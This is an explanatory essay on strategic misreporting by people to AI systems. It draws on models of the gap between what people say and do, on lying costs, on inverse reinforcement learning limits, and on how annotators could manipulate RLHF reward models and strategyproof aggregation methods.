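# Does the gap between what people say and what they do grow when an AI acts on what they say?

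## What people say, what they do, and an AI that acts on both

AI assistants act on both what users say they want and what users' behavior suggests they want, and the two often disagree. Suppose a user tells a scheduling assistant that she wants five hours of exercise a week, but her calendar for the past few months shows two. How many hours the assistant should schedule for next week depends on why she said five. She may mean it, or she may have picked the figure to influence the assistant. One proposed way to tell is to vary how much weight the assistant gives her statement and see whether she changes what she says.

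A person's *report* is what she tells a system about her preferences or circumstances. The *report-behavior gap* is the difference between her report and what her behavior suggests she wants, which is three hours in this example. Her *sincere report* is what she would say if nothing depended on the answer and she were not trying to influence anyone. A sincere report can still be wrong, because people misjudge themselves even when they have no incentive to misreport.

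Some calendar software already learns a user's preferences from her past appointments, and the system in *I Want It That Way* (2023) lets users state scheduling preferences, and how much each one matters, in ordinary language. *Rhythm of Work* (2023), a study of how information workers arrange their meetings, found only limited alignment between preferences and practices. Health psychologists have measured the gap many times for exercise. *The intention-behaviour gap in physical activity* (2023) pooled 25 samples with 29,600 people and found that 47.6% of those who intended to be physically active did not follow through. Few of them probably had much to gain by misleading a researcher about their plans, though some may have wanted to look good. So a gap of three hours is, on its own, weak evidence that someone is deliberately misreporting.

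### Three readings of the gap

The five hours may be an *aspiration*, a sincere wish to be or act differently. The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the word more narrowly, for the process of working to care about something new. In *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, Katsafanas (2019) retells Callard's example of Jane, a student who wants to appreciate music for its own sake but does not yet. Jane may promise herself chocolates for listening a little longer, but she would turn down any incentive that did not bring her closer to valuing music. Katsafanas doubts Callard's claim that aspirants act on a special kind of reason, and he offers a case of his own that is close to the calendar user's. He once detested running but wanted to enjoy it. He kept at it, partly because it cleared his mind and got him outside, and he ended up loving it.

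That dispute makes little difference to what the assistant should do. On either account, the two hours reflect a person she is trying to stop being, and booking two would keep her that way. The assistant should increase the hours gradually and favor kinds of exercise she might come to like. It should also treat the five-hour figure as provisional, because an aspirant only partly understands what she is after.

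With *weak will*, she has already concluded that five hours would be best, but on Thursday evening she stays on the couch anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives Donald Davidson's definition, in which an agent does something intentionally while believing that an alternative is open to her and judging that the alternative would be better all things considered. The assistant should take five hours as the target and help her keep to it, with fixed slots, a fallback for rainy days and perhaps a cancel button that takes some effort to press. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) lends some support to the planning. Across 109 samples, the researchers found a correlation of 0.41 between the intention to exercise and actual exercise, and they traced part of the link through action planning, coping planning (deciding in advance what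 to do about obstacles) and control over the action once it is under way. Their analysis does not show that giving someone a plan will make her exercise more.

Not everyone accepts that weak will exists. R. M. Hare held that a person who fails to do what she says she ought to do either was psychologically unable to do it or does not really judge that she ought to, and is using "ought" to mention what most people would say. On Hare's view, if she could have exercised more, the two hours on her calendar show how much she really thinks she ought to exercise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts that both kinds of case occur but denies that they are the only kinds, citing J. L. Austin's diner, who takes two portions of ice cream calmly and in full control of himself. That seems right, but people do pay lip service to exercise. If she would say five hours even with nothing at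 stake, because that is what people usually say, her report is sincere in the sense defined above, but the assistant learns little from it.

In *strategic misreporting*, she departs from her sincere report to change what the assistant does. Suppose she wants three and a half hours, colleagues are competing for the same slots, and she believes the assistant will settle halfway between the hours she asks for and the two hours on her calendar. Asking for three and a half would get her only two and three quarters, so she asks for five to get the three and a half she wants.

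Neither locked slots nor gentle encouragement would help her, and an assistant that took five at face value would overshoot. It would be better to change the rule so that she gains nothing by exaggerating. Economists call a rule *strategyproof*, or incentive-compatible, when no one gains by misreporting. *Social Distancing via Social Scheduling* (2021) contains such a rule for assigning time slots. It takes people in an order that does not depend on their reports, sets prices that a person's own report cannot change, and gives each person the best available slots according to her report. If she claims to need less time than she does, she may pay for slots too short to use. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the idea to people whose judgments train an AI system. The training method is strategyproof if no labeler gains by misreporting her preferences,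 whatever the other labelers submit.

Some gaps fit none of these readings. Her "exercise" may include the walk to work, which no calendar records. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross-section*, complain that researchers often compare a broad intention ("exercise regularly") with a narrow measure of behavior (minutes last week), which makes the link between the two look weaker than it is. They also cite a study in which 71% of the variation in daily intentions to be active was from day to day within the same person, so the five hours she intends on Sunday might be three by Wednesday. The choice of measure also matters with AI systems. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said they valued in a chatbot's answers with how they rated actual answers. Their stated priorities matched their ratings when the researchers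 measured an attribute by how strong other people perceived a model to be on it, but not when they measured it by a feature of the text.

People may also be bad at putting what they want into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar pairs. An agent given only a person's past choices predicted 74% of their later ones, while an agent given only their instructions predicted 71%. Two past choices were enough for an agent to predict as well as it did from the instructions. People had no reason to mislead the agent, since its choices could decide their bonuses. When an AI facing the same task wrote the instructions, agents using them did about as well as agents using the choices, so the main problem was how people wrote their instructions.

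### Why designers ask at all

Even if choices predict behavior better than words do, an assistant that learns only from a user's calendar may miss what she wants. It might predict two hours of exercise next week and would probably be right. Ellis and Huang scored their agents against each person's own later choices, but a weak-willed user wants help with those choices. Her behavior depends on both what she wants and how well she pursues it. She could exercise for two hours because she wants two and manages her time perfectly, or because she wants five and keeps failing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observation can separate the two explanations without further assumptions, so designers turn to users' reports to supply them.

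The proof calls what the person wants her reward function, *R*, and whatever turns her wants into actions her planner, *p*. The planner takes in a reward function and puts out a policy, π, which is a rule giving an action for every situation. An observer who watches forever learns only π, and any pair with *p*(*R*) = π fits what he sees. For any *R*, some planner produces π from it, because a planner can ignore its input and always return π. Observation therefore rules out no reward function. This is also a practical problem for the assistant, because whatever it does, its shortfall is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function it cannot exclude.

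The usual response to such results is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function, and found that this preference does not solve the problem. Three of the simplest explanations are absurd. In the first, the user wants nothing and her planner produces her week anyway. In the second, she wants exactly what she does at each moment and always picks the option she wants most right then. In the third, she wants the opposite of everything she does and always picks the worst option. A programmer who had her policy could write any of these with a few extra lines, whereas a sensible account must also specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. A worse problem is that flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward function in a sensible account gives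 another account that predicts the same calendar and is about as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with informal arguments.

Later work has analyzed the problem in more detail but has not solved it. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer rewards from behavior. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyzes how far behavior leaves rewards undetermined and what happens when the assumed model of behavior is wrong. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis to people who discount the future hyperbolically, giving disproportionate weight to rewards that come soon. Hyperbolic discounting is a common model of weak will. *Dynamic Discrete Choice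 and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the inference as ill-posed.

Yet people routinely judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior, which they could not have learned from observation alone. Taking a user at her word is an assumption of this kind, because talking to an assistant is also behavior, and her report helps only if the designer assumes that it carries information about what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against relying too heavily on self-assessment, because something as trivial as the order of questions can change what people say about their own values. The assumption is even less reliable if the user is choosing her words to steer the assistant.

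### The test

*Leverage* is how much a change in the report changes what the system does. The proposed test is to raise leverage, hold all else fixed, and see whether the gap between report and behavior grows. For example, an experimenter might randomly assign users to two versions of the scheduling assistant, telling one group that it will mostly go by their calendars and the other that it will mostly go by what they say. Both groups would answer the same question about the same kind of week.

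Write *b* for the hours her behavior suggests, *s* for her sincere report and λ for leverage. The gap is then

*G*(λ) = (*s* − *b*) + *m*(λ) + *e*(λ),

where *m* is what she adds in order to steer the assistant and *e* is any other change in her answer that comes with leverage. Both are zero when the report has no leverage. The test rests on two premises:

1. Strategic gaps rise with leverage, so *m*(λ) grows as λ does.
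2. Sincere gaps do not, so *e*(λ) stays at zero.

If both premises hold, any growth in the gap is strategic misreporting. If the first fails, there may be a good deal of misreporting even when the gap stays flat. If the second fails, the gap may grow for other reasons. The test also assumes that the user shades her report away from her behavior. A user who sincerely wants five hours but fears that the assistant will overdo it might say three, and her gap would shrink as leverage rose.

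*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to recommendation algorithms. In their model, a naive user responds to each song or video in whatever way benefits her most at that moment, so her response doesn't depend on the algorithm. A strategic user also considers how her response will shape later recommendations. If users' beliefs about the algorithm change while the songs or videos stay the same, only strategic users should behave differently. Cen and colleagues distinguish this strategic behavior from the conflict of someone torn between junk and healthy content, which comes from her own inconsistent preferences.

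Their model also implies two conditions on the scheduling test. First, the user responds to the leverage she believes she has, whatever the software really does. Second, her behavior can be a signal too. If she knows that the assistant learns from her calendar, she might block out gym hours she doesn't intend to use, and *b* would then change along with her report. Using a calendar from before she started using the assistant avoids this.

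A report's leverage can come from the chance that it counts or from the weight it gets. Imagine an assistant that books the five hours a user asked for in one week out of ten, picked at random, and otherwise books two. Another books 2.3 hours every week, a tenth of the way from two to five. Over time both average 2.3 hours. But if the user exaggerates, only the first will ever book the full amount, which affects how much exaggeration is in her interest. Ellis and Huang used chance. They drew each person's bonus from one of four sets of decisions, and an agent following that person's written instructions made one of those sets. Recommender systems typically use weights. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) analyzes how a platform should set them when some behaviors reveal users' preferences more faithfully than others, or are noisier or easier to game, although in that paper content producers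 do the gaming.

*Stakes* are how much the assistant's action matters to her, regardless of how much her report influences it. The stakes are low if the assistant follows her report exactly but only adds sessions that she can delete with a tap. If it buys nonrefundable classes, the stakes are high even when it ignores her report and uses the calendar instead.

The main confound is that more leverage usually means higher stakes, which may make people think harder before they answer. A user who says five without much thought might check her week and say three once she knows the assistant will book whatever she says, without meaning to mislead anyone.

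## What theory predicts when one person reports to one system

The first premise of the test is that strategic misreporting grows with leverage, because people have more reason to shade the truth when their words have more effect. For one person dealing with one system, standard models support this premise only under certain conditions. Under others, misreporting stays flat as leverage rises, or grows at first and then shrinks.

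### Why mislead a system that serves you

If the assistant's objective matched the user's exactly and it treated what she said as true, she would gain nothing by misleading it. Most systems don't fully meet both conditions.

Many AI systems that act on what a person tells them also serve other people. An office assistant that allocates meeting rooms and quiet mornings among twenty employees has to turn some requests down, and an employee who overstates her need gets more at her colleagues' expense. Other systems set prices. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) give the example of firms that use a shopper's browsing history to decide what to charge her, which gives her a reason to browse like someone who won't pay much. Borrowers open and close accounts to raise their credit scores for a similar reason. A user who tells a store's chatbot her budget also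 has a reason to understate it.

She may also agree with the system about the outcome but distrust how it responds to what she says. She then asks for more than she wants if she thinks it discounts her words, and says less than she feels if she thinks it overreacts, for example by playing only jazz for a month after she praises one jazz record.

These motives lead to different predictions. The employee who wants meeting rooms would like the system to go as far as possible in one direction. The distrustful user wants a particular outcome and exaggerates only as much as she needs to get it.

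### When lying costs nothing

Of the two kinds of leverage, the chance that a report counts is simpler to analyze than the weight it gets. Suppose the assistant follows the user's report *r* with probability *p* and otherwise books *b*, the hours her calendar suggests. If *u* is the value she puts on what it books, her expected payoff is

*p* · *u*(*r*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*b*).

Her report appears only in the first term, and *p* multiplies the whole of that term. Lowering *p* therefore shrinks the term by the same proportion whatever she reports, and her best report stays the same. If asking for five hours beats asking for three when *p* is 0.9, it also beats it when *p* is 0.01. She is indifferent to what she reports only when *p* = 0, so the misreport is the same size at every *p* above zero. An experimenter who compared users whose reports had a 10% chance of counting with users whose reports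 had a 90% chance would find the same gap in both groups, even if everyone was lying.

This argument relies on expected utility, which often fails to describe how people handle risk. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, show that the result holds without it. In their *invariance theorem*, a person makes a decision that takes effect with some probability, and otherwise a fixed outcome occurs that she cannot influence. If she cares only about outcomes, she prefers the same option at every positive probability.

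The theorem assumes that she ranks her options consistently and respects *first-order stochastic dominance*. One gamble dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it gives her at least as high a chance of getting something she likes at least as much. For someone who likes money, a coin flip between $1 and $4 dominates a coin flip between $1 and $3. Respecting dominance means never preferring the dominated gamble. This is a weak requirement, and she can still be very cautious or give too much weight to small probabilities. Cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of how people actually choose under risk, satisfies it. Dominance also depends on her own ranking of outcomes, so she may care about fairness or envy her colleagues.

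*Supplementary Materials for Social preferences or sacred values?* (2022) proves this in two steps. Suppose she asks for five hours rather than three when her report counts with probability 0.9. Then she must like getting five at least as much as getting three, because if she liked three better, asking for three would have given her the dominant gamble and she would have chosen it. It follows that asking for five gives her the dominant gamble at every other probability too, since changing the probability only changes the chance of the fixed outcome that both gambles share.

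The theorem no longer applies once the act of reporting matters to her in itself. Chen and Schonger wanted to detect a sense of duty, so they added a term for what a person feels about her decision whether or not it takes effect. Her payoff becomes

*p* · *u*(*r*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*b*) + *v*(*r*),

where *v*(*r*) is how she feels about saying *r*. The chance multiplies the consequences but leaves *v* alone. When *p* is small, *v* dominates and she says whatever sits best with her. As *p* grows, the consequences pull her away from it. In their donation experiments people did become more generous as their decisions became less likely to count.

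Discomfort at lying works like this, with *v* highest at the sincere report, and it could make the first premise true, but only if it is a matter of degree. Chen and Schonger also consider a person who always puts duty first and uses consequences only to break ties, and her choice does not change with *p* either. So a gap that stays the same could come from users who would never lie or from users who feel no discomfort at lying.

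Invariance can also fail for people who care about averages. Chen and Schonger describe a donor who wants a charity to receive a certain amount in expectation, so she gives more when her gift is less likely to go through. Similarly, if a user cares about her total exercise over the year and her report counts in only one week out of ten, she might ask for a lot of exercise in that week to make up for the other nine.

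### When lying has a cost

Now suppose the system uses weights. It does

*a* = (1 − *w*)*b* + *wr*,

where *w* is the weight on the report. Each extra unit of *a* is worth *k* to the user, and departing from her sincere report *s* costs her (*c*/2)(*r* − *s*)². Because of the square, small lies are cheap and each further step costs more than the last. Raising her report by one unit raises the action by *w*, which is worth *kw* to her, and adds *c*(*r* − *s*) to her cost. She stops where the two are equal, so her misreport is

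*r* − *s* = *kw*/*c*.

Doubling the weight doubles the misreport. If leverage is instead the probability *p* that a report counts, *p* replaces *w* in the formula, because the report earns her *kp* per unit on average. In this case the first premise holds exactly, and the employee who wants meeting rooms fits the model well.

The formula with *p* assumes that she bears the cost of lying whether or not her report counts. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) names several sources of such costs. People may dislike lying. Lying can take work, as when a manager spends time manipulating the numbers. And someone may check the report and impose a penalty, as a tax auditor does. She bears the discomfort and effort whenever she lies, but the penalty may depend on whether her report counts. If the company checks only the reports it acts on, *p* multiplies the penalty as well as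 the gain. She then maximizes *p*[*kr* − (*c*/2)(*r* − *s*)²], and her misreport is *k*/*c* at every positive *p*. If fear of getting caught were a user's only reason for honesty, her misreport would be the same at a 10% chance as at 90%, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

The prediction also depends on people minding large lies more than small ones. Some people may mind all lies equally. Such a user reports sincerely until the expected gain from lying outweighs her fixed aversion to it, and then she switches directly to the lie that suits her best. The experimenter would detect this change only if he or she happened to pick one level of leverage below the switch and one above it.

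### When she wants a particular outcome

Someone planning her workouts does not want them to last as long as possible. Let *t* be the action she would like best, and suppose she loses (1/2)(*a* − *t*)² when the system does something else. Exaggerating now helps less and less as the action approaches *t*. The marginal gain from a higher report is *w*(*t* − *a*) and the marginal cost is still *c*(*r* − *s*). Setting them equal gives

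*r* − *s* = *w*[*t* − (1 − *w*)*b* − *ws*] / (*c* + *w*²).

The bracket is the amount by which the system would miss her ideal if she reported sincerely.

Suppose her calendar shows 50-minute workouts, but she would sincerely say 60 and wants the assistant to book exactly 60. Let *c* be 0.1, so that a ten-minute lie bothers her a tenth as much as a workout that is ten minutes off. The table gives her misreport in minutes at several weights and, for comparison, that of someone who minds lying as much as she does but wants as much as possible, with *k* = 1.

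| Weight on report | Misreport if she wants as much as possible | Misreport if she wants 60 | Minutes booked if she is sincere | Minutes booked after she misreports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 8.2 | 51 | 51.8 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 11.1 | 53 | 56.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.1 | 55 | 58.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.0 | 59 | 59.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The user who wants 60 minutes exaggerates to offset the assistant's discount. She exaggerates most, by about 11.6 minutes, when the assistant gives her report a weight of 0.23. She exaggerates less when the weight is very low, because a lie barely moves the schedule and isn't worth much discomfort, and less when it is high, because the truth already gets her nearly what she wants.

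The test can therefore miss strategic misreporting, depending on which weights it compares. Weights of 0.01 and 0.9 both produce a misreport of just under one minute, so an experimenter who compared them would conclude that she doesn't respond to leverage. One who compared 0.3 with 0.9 would see the gap shrink by ten minutes and, on the first premise, would find no sign of strategy.

Changing the penalty for lying moves the peak, but it stays below a weight of one half as long as her sincere answer is what she wants. With no penalty, her exaggeration only shrinks as the weight increases above zero. She reports whatever brings the blend to 60, which means exaggerating by 90 minutes at a weight of 0.1 and by 10 at a weight of 0.5. The user who asked for five hours of exercise to get three and a half was doing the same thing. A weight above 1 describes an assistant that overreacts. If it added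 15 minutes for every 10 she requested beyond her habit, she would understate what she wants by about 3 minutes.

She would not have misreported if the assistant had given her report a chance of being followed each week instead of a weight. In a week when her report counted, she would get exactly what she asked for, so she would ask for the 60 she wanted.

The predictions change if she wants something other than what she would sincerely say. Perhaps she would say 60 if nothing depended on it, but she wants the assistant to block out 80 because a long gym slot keeps meetings away. If the assistant acts on her report with chance *p*, she misreports by *p*(*t* − *s*)/(*p* + *c*), which comes to 10 minutes at a chance of 0.1, 15 at 0.3 and 18 at 0.9. The misreport keeps rising with the chance, but most of the rise comes at low chances. If the assistant instead gives her report a weight, she exaggerates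 by 26 minutes at 0.1, 43 at 0.3 and 21 at 0.9. This is the same rise and fall as before, except that she still exaggerates by 18 minutes at full weight. Full weight leaves no discount to offset, so those 18 minutes come from her wanting more than she would sincerely claim.

The same kind of offsetting appears in models where the audience is a crowd. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) consider a financial analyst who wants investors to value a stock above its true worth. Some investors believe her, and the rest work out the true value. If her claims have no upper limit, she inflates them until the average response is the one she wants. For example, if the stock is worth $100, she wants the market to act as if it were worth $110, and a quarter of investors are credulous, she claims $140. The fewer investors believe her, the more she exaggerates, much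 as the user does when nothing discourages lying and the assistant gives her report little weight.

So far the discount has been a fixed feature of the system. In Kartik's model of lying costs, it arises because the receiver expects exaggeration. A sender knows a number between 0 and 1, say the quality of her work, and wants the receiver to think it is higher than it is. The receiver wants to get it right. Lying is bad for her in itself, and each step away from the truth is worse than the last. Kartik finds that she almost always overstates, and that the receiver allows for this and is not systematically fooled. She keeps exaggerating because if she told the truth, he would discount that too and conclude that the number was lower than it is. If the two of them wanted the same action, she could tell the truth and he could believe it. The model has some laboratory support, as de Haan, Offerman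 and Sloof (2011) found that it fit their data on such communication best.

Kartik also shows that a sender can be deterred from exaggerating if she thinks the receiver might be credulous. A big exaggeration could push a credulous receiver further than she wants, and this risk works much like a penalty for lying. A user who isn't sure whether her assistant discounts what she says has a similar reason to exaggerate less.

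His scale has a maximum, which limits what the receiver can learn from exaggerated claims. Senders with low numbers can each claim a bit more than the next one down, so the receiver can still tell them apart. Those with high numbers don't have enough room to do this, so they all make the highest claim. The smaller the penalty for lying, the more senders end up there. A scheduling app may also have a maximum. If its slider stops at 90 minutes and lying carries no penalty, the user who wants 60 asks for 90 at every positive weight up to 0.25, so raising the leverage within that range doesn't change her report.

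### Why a designer might underweight reports

Exaggeration need not do a designer any harm. If every user added ten minutes, the assistant could subtract ten. It becomes a problem when some people exaggerate more than others. Frankel and Kartik describe each person by a *natural action*, which is what she would do if the system ignored it, and a *gaming ability*, which covers her skill at manipulation, her willingness to engage in it and how much she stands to gain. In the terms used here the natural action is her sincere report. What the designer sees is

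*x* = *η* + *mβγ*,

where *η* is the natural action, *γ* is gaming ability, *β* is the weight the designer puts on the data and *m* is how easy the data are to manipulate, or how high the stakes are. The second term is *kw*/*c* in other letters, and Frankel and Kartik get it from the same kind of squared cost.

The designer can't tell whether someone who requests a long slot needs one or is just good at asking. The more weight he gives to requests, the more the differences between them reflect gaming rather than need. *Muddled Information*, by Frankel and Kartik (2019), finds the same pattern in a more general signaling model. When people in that model have stronger incentives to take a higher action, their actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about what they would naturally do.

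Suppose need and gaming ability are unrelated and vary by the same amount, and *m* is 1. The designer first collects reports that affect nothing. These reports are perfectly accurate, so he gives them a weight of 1. People then start gaming, and when he refits the model to the new data, the best weight is 0.5. At that weight people game less, the data improve, and the next fit gives 0.8. If he keeps refitting, the weight settles at about 0.68, which is the best weight for the amount of gaming it produces.

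He could do better with a weight of 0.59. Because 0.68 is already the best weight for the data he has, lowering it a little hardly hurts his use of those data, but it reduces gaming and so makes the data noticeably better. Relative to the natural variation in need, his average squared error is 0.32 at a weight of 0.68 and 0.29 at 0.59. At a weight of 1 it is 1, which is no better than ignoring the reports. The gain from lowering the weight to 0.59 is small in this example, but Frankel and Kartik show that it can be large when the people with the lowest natural actions are the best at gaming. One example might be sellers with poor products buying the most fake reviews.

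The designer has to commit to the lower weight. Once people have responded to 0.59, their reports are good enough to justify a weight of 0.74, and he will be tempted to raise it. An assistant that kept retraining on its users' latest reports would raise the weight automatically. Competition can have the same effect. A bank that made less use of credit scores than the current data justified would lose out to its rivals, so the market ends up at the higher weight.

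The advice can reverse if the designer values gaming ability itself. A college may want students who are good at preparing for tests, and the designer of an assistant that rations slots may want to know who cares enough to push for one. In the example above, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the designer wants to measure, he should give the data more weight than repeated refitting would settle on.

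I would add a different qualification, but it belongs to the user who wants 60-minute workouts.

 

Frankel and Kartik assume that everyone wants a higher allocation, but she does not. When the system gives her report full weight, she reports sincerely and gets what she wants. If the designer cuts the weight to 0.59 to discourage gaming, she starts exaggerating by about five minutes. A designer therefore needs some idea of why people misreport before deciding how much to trust what they say.

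### What the first premise needs

Suppose leverage is the chance that the system acts on a user's report. For her misreporting to grow with leverage, she must want something other than what she would sincerely say, and lying must have a downside for her that grows with the size of the lie and applies even when the system doesn't act on the report. If both conditions hold, she misreports more with every increase in the chance. Without that downside, she misreports by the same amount at any chance above zero, and if she wants only what she would sincerely say, she doesn't misreport at all.

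Weights demand more. The premise holds for people who always want more, like the employee after meeting rooms. For someone with a particular outcome in mind, suppose that both her sincere report and her ideal lie above what her behavior suggests. Her misreport then rises all the way to full weight only if *t* is more than twice as far from *b* as *s* is, and only if

*c* ≥ (*t* − *b*) / [(*t* − *b*) − 2(*s* − *b*)].

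The user who would say 60, wants 80 and usually does 50 meets the first condition. To meet the second, she would need a *c* of at least 3, meaning that a ten-minute lie bothers her three times as much as a workout that is ten minutes off. Probably few people mind lying to a calendar that much. An experimenter who has to use weights could keep them low, in the range where the misreport still rises, but he would need to know roughly where it peaks, which depends on how much his users mind lying.

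Under either kind of leverage, the scale must leave her room to exaggerate further. The stakes must also stay fixed, because in *kw*/*c*, doubling what the outcome is worth to her has the same effect as doubling the weight on her report.

Including a group whose reports cannot count at all would help in cases where misreporting does not vary with leverage. A user with even a slight preference for honesty has no reason to lie at zero leverage, so a misreport that is the same at 10% and 90% would still appear as a difference between this group and the others. However, people may also answer less carefully when nothing depends on what they say.

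## What theory and voting experiments show when many people report to one system

The scheduling assistant had one user, but developers train chatbots on the judgments of many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a system's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices how to score new answers. Developers then train the system to give answers that score well. They usually fit a single reward model to everyone's choices, so the effect of one person's report depends on what the others report and on how the training method combines the reports.

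### Exaggerating against an average

Suppose five people each say how cautious a shared assistant should be, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the assistant uses the mean of their answers. Their ideals are 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80, and each wants a result as close to her ideal as possible. Honest reports give a mean of 50. Ana, whose ideal is 60, can get a result closer to it by exaggerating. If the others are honest, she would have to say 110 to bring the mean to 60, but the scale stops at 100. She says 100, which moves the result to 58.

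Ana's report has a weight of 1/5. If the designer raised it to 1/2 and let the other four, whose ideals average 47.5, share the rest, she would say 72.5 and get 60. With full weight she would say 60. Ana exaggerates less as her weight grows, like the user who wanted 60-minute workouts, except that the other people's mean takes the place of the calendar.

Adding people to the group lowers each person's weight. If Ana doesn't mind lying, she reports 100 in any group of five or more whose other members average 47.5. If she dislikes lying even as mildly as the workout user did, she overstates by about 14 points in a group of five but by only an eighth of a point in a group of a thousand. So in a very large group, a slight dislike of lying can turn extreme reports into nearly honest ones.

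If the others exaggerate too, the people at 20 and 40 say 0, the people at 60 and 80 say 100, and the person at 50 says 50. None of them can gain by changing her answer alone. The mean is still 50, but only because these ideals are spread evenly around 50. If the person at 20 wanted 45 instead, honest reports would average 55, but exaggerated ones would still average 50.

If the assistant uses the median instead, honest reports still give 50, but Ana can no longer improve on that. Any report above 50 leaves the median unchanged, and a report below 50 can only move it further from her ideal. The same is true for everyone, whatever the others report, as long as each person likes the result less the further it moves from her ideal in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*, and the median is strategyproof when everyone has them.

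The median remains strategyproof even if some people's reports count for more. If the designer counted Ana's report three times, the median would move to 60, and she would still have no reason to exaggerate. So her influence can grow under the median without making lying more profitable. But with a single vote, she also loses nothing by exaggerating, because reporting either 60 or 100 leaves the result at 50.

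### How RLHF rewards false rankings

RLHF usually collects comparisons instead of numbers. The standard method assumes that each answer *a* has a score *u*(*a*), and that people choose *a* over *b* with probability

e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)).

A reward model is trained by finding the scores that best fit annotators' choices between answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied the case where annotators want different things and the model doesn't know who made which choice. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by their *Borda count*, which is how often each answer wins on average against the alternatives. The Borda count is also an old voting rule, and voting theorists have long known that it can reward people for misreporting their preferences.

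Suppose five annotators each compare every pair of four answers, A, B, C and D. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, C, A, D. B wins 12 of its 15 comparisons and A wins 11, so B gets the highest score even though three of the five like A best. If one of those three pretends to prefer C and D to B, B drops to 10 wins and the system learns to favor A, because of two false labels out of thirty. Real annotators rarely know the totals or judge every pair, so they would find it much harder to tell which false labels would help the answer they prefer.

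Comparisons also record which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that learns from the feedback of mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Low-income students care about the grants far more, but every choice counts equally, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. A low-income student who understood this might rank answers that mention the grants above better answers on other subjects. Those rankings would misreport her preferences but could move the chatbot toward what serves students best overall.

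Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that learns a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that designers can see where annotators disagree. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. In one version of the method, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with the helpfulness ratings alone, 77% with the harmlessness ratings alone, and 53% with the two combined. The method can detect that people are applying different standards, but it probably can't detect strategic labeling, because a strategic label looks just like a sincere one from someone with unusual tastes.

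### What a strategyproof method costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that labelers care how the trained system behaves and value each answer according to its qualities. It proves that labelers can manipulate two existing methods designed for people with diverse preferences. Pessimistic Social Welfare uses cautious estimates to choose the behavior with the highest average reward across labelers. MaxMin-RLHF chooses the behavior that is best for the worst-off labeler.

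The proof uses an example with two labelers, one who cares only about warmth and one who cares only about detail. A balanced answer has half a unit of each, and a warm answer has three quarters of a unit of warmth and no detail. If both labelers are honest, the first method picks the balanced answer because its total value is 1 and the warm answer's is 0.75. But the first labeler can claim to dislike detail as much as she likes warmth. The balanced answer then seems worthless to her, its total falls to 0.5, and the method picks the warm one. Her true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The same lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF if the second labeler cares equally about both qualities.

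She told the truth about warmth but misreported on detail, which she doesn't care about at all. An experimenter who measured the gap only on warmth would miss the misreport.

A single strategic labeler can do far more damage than this. Suppose she wants humor and everyone else mildly prefers warm answers. One answer is very warm. The other has a trace of humor and a lot of exclamation marks, which nobody cares about. If she reports the strongest preference for exclamation marks that the method allows, her report outweighs the others' mild preferences combined, and Pessimistic Social Welfare picks the second answer. She gets slightly more humor, while the others lose nearly all the benefit they could have had. This worst case depends on the others having weak preferences and on the available answers differing in a quality that is irrelevant to everyone.

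The paper proves that with *k* labelers, any method that prevents such lies (a strategyproof method) can do *k* times worse than the best possible policy. With five labelers, it might achieve only a fifth of the available reward. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers votes among three or more options. Roughly, a rule that never rewards lying must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Suppose the method always follows Ana. She loves one answer and likes a second almost as much, while the other four labelers love the second and get almost nothing from the first. The method picks the first, which is worth about a fifth as much to the group. The median avoided this problem in the caution example because everyone's preferences were single-peaked, which the theorem does not assume.

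The paper's own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates, the values that best fit the data), relies on a similar exception. It uses each labeler's comparisons to estimate how much she cares about each quality and how uncertain that estimate is. It then takes the median across labelers for each quality separately and chooses the behavior that does best if the estimates are off in the least favorable direction.

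This works only if the system can vary each quality independently, so that labelers in effect vote on each one separately. That is a strong assumption, since a chatbot can't always be both brief and thorough. Even then, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can tip a median from slightly positive to slightly negative, which can let a labeler gain by lying. The upper bound on that gain halves when she makes four times as many comparisons.

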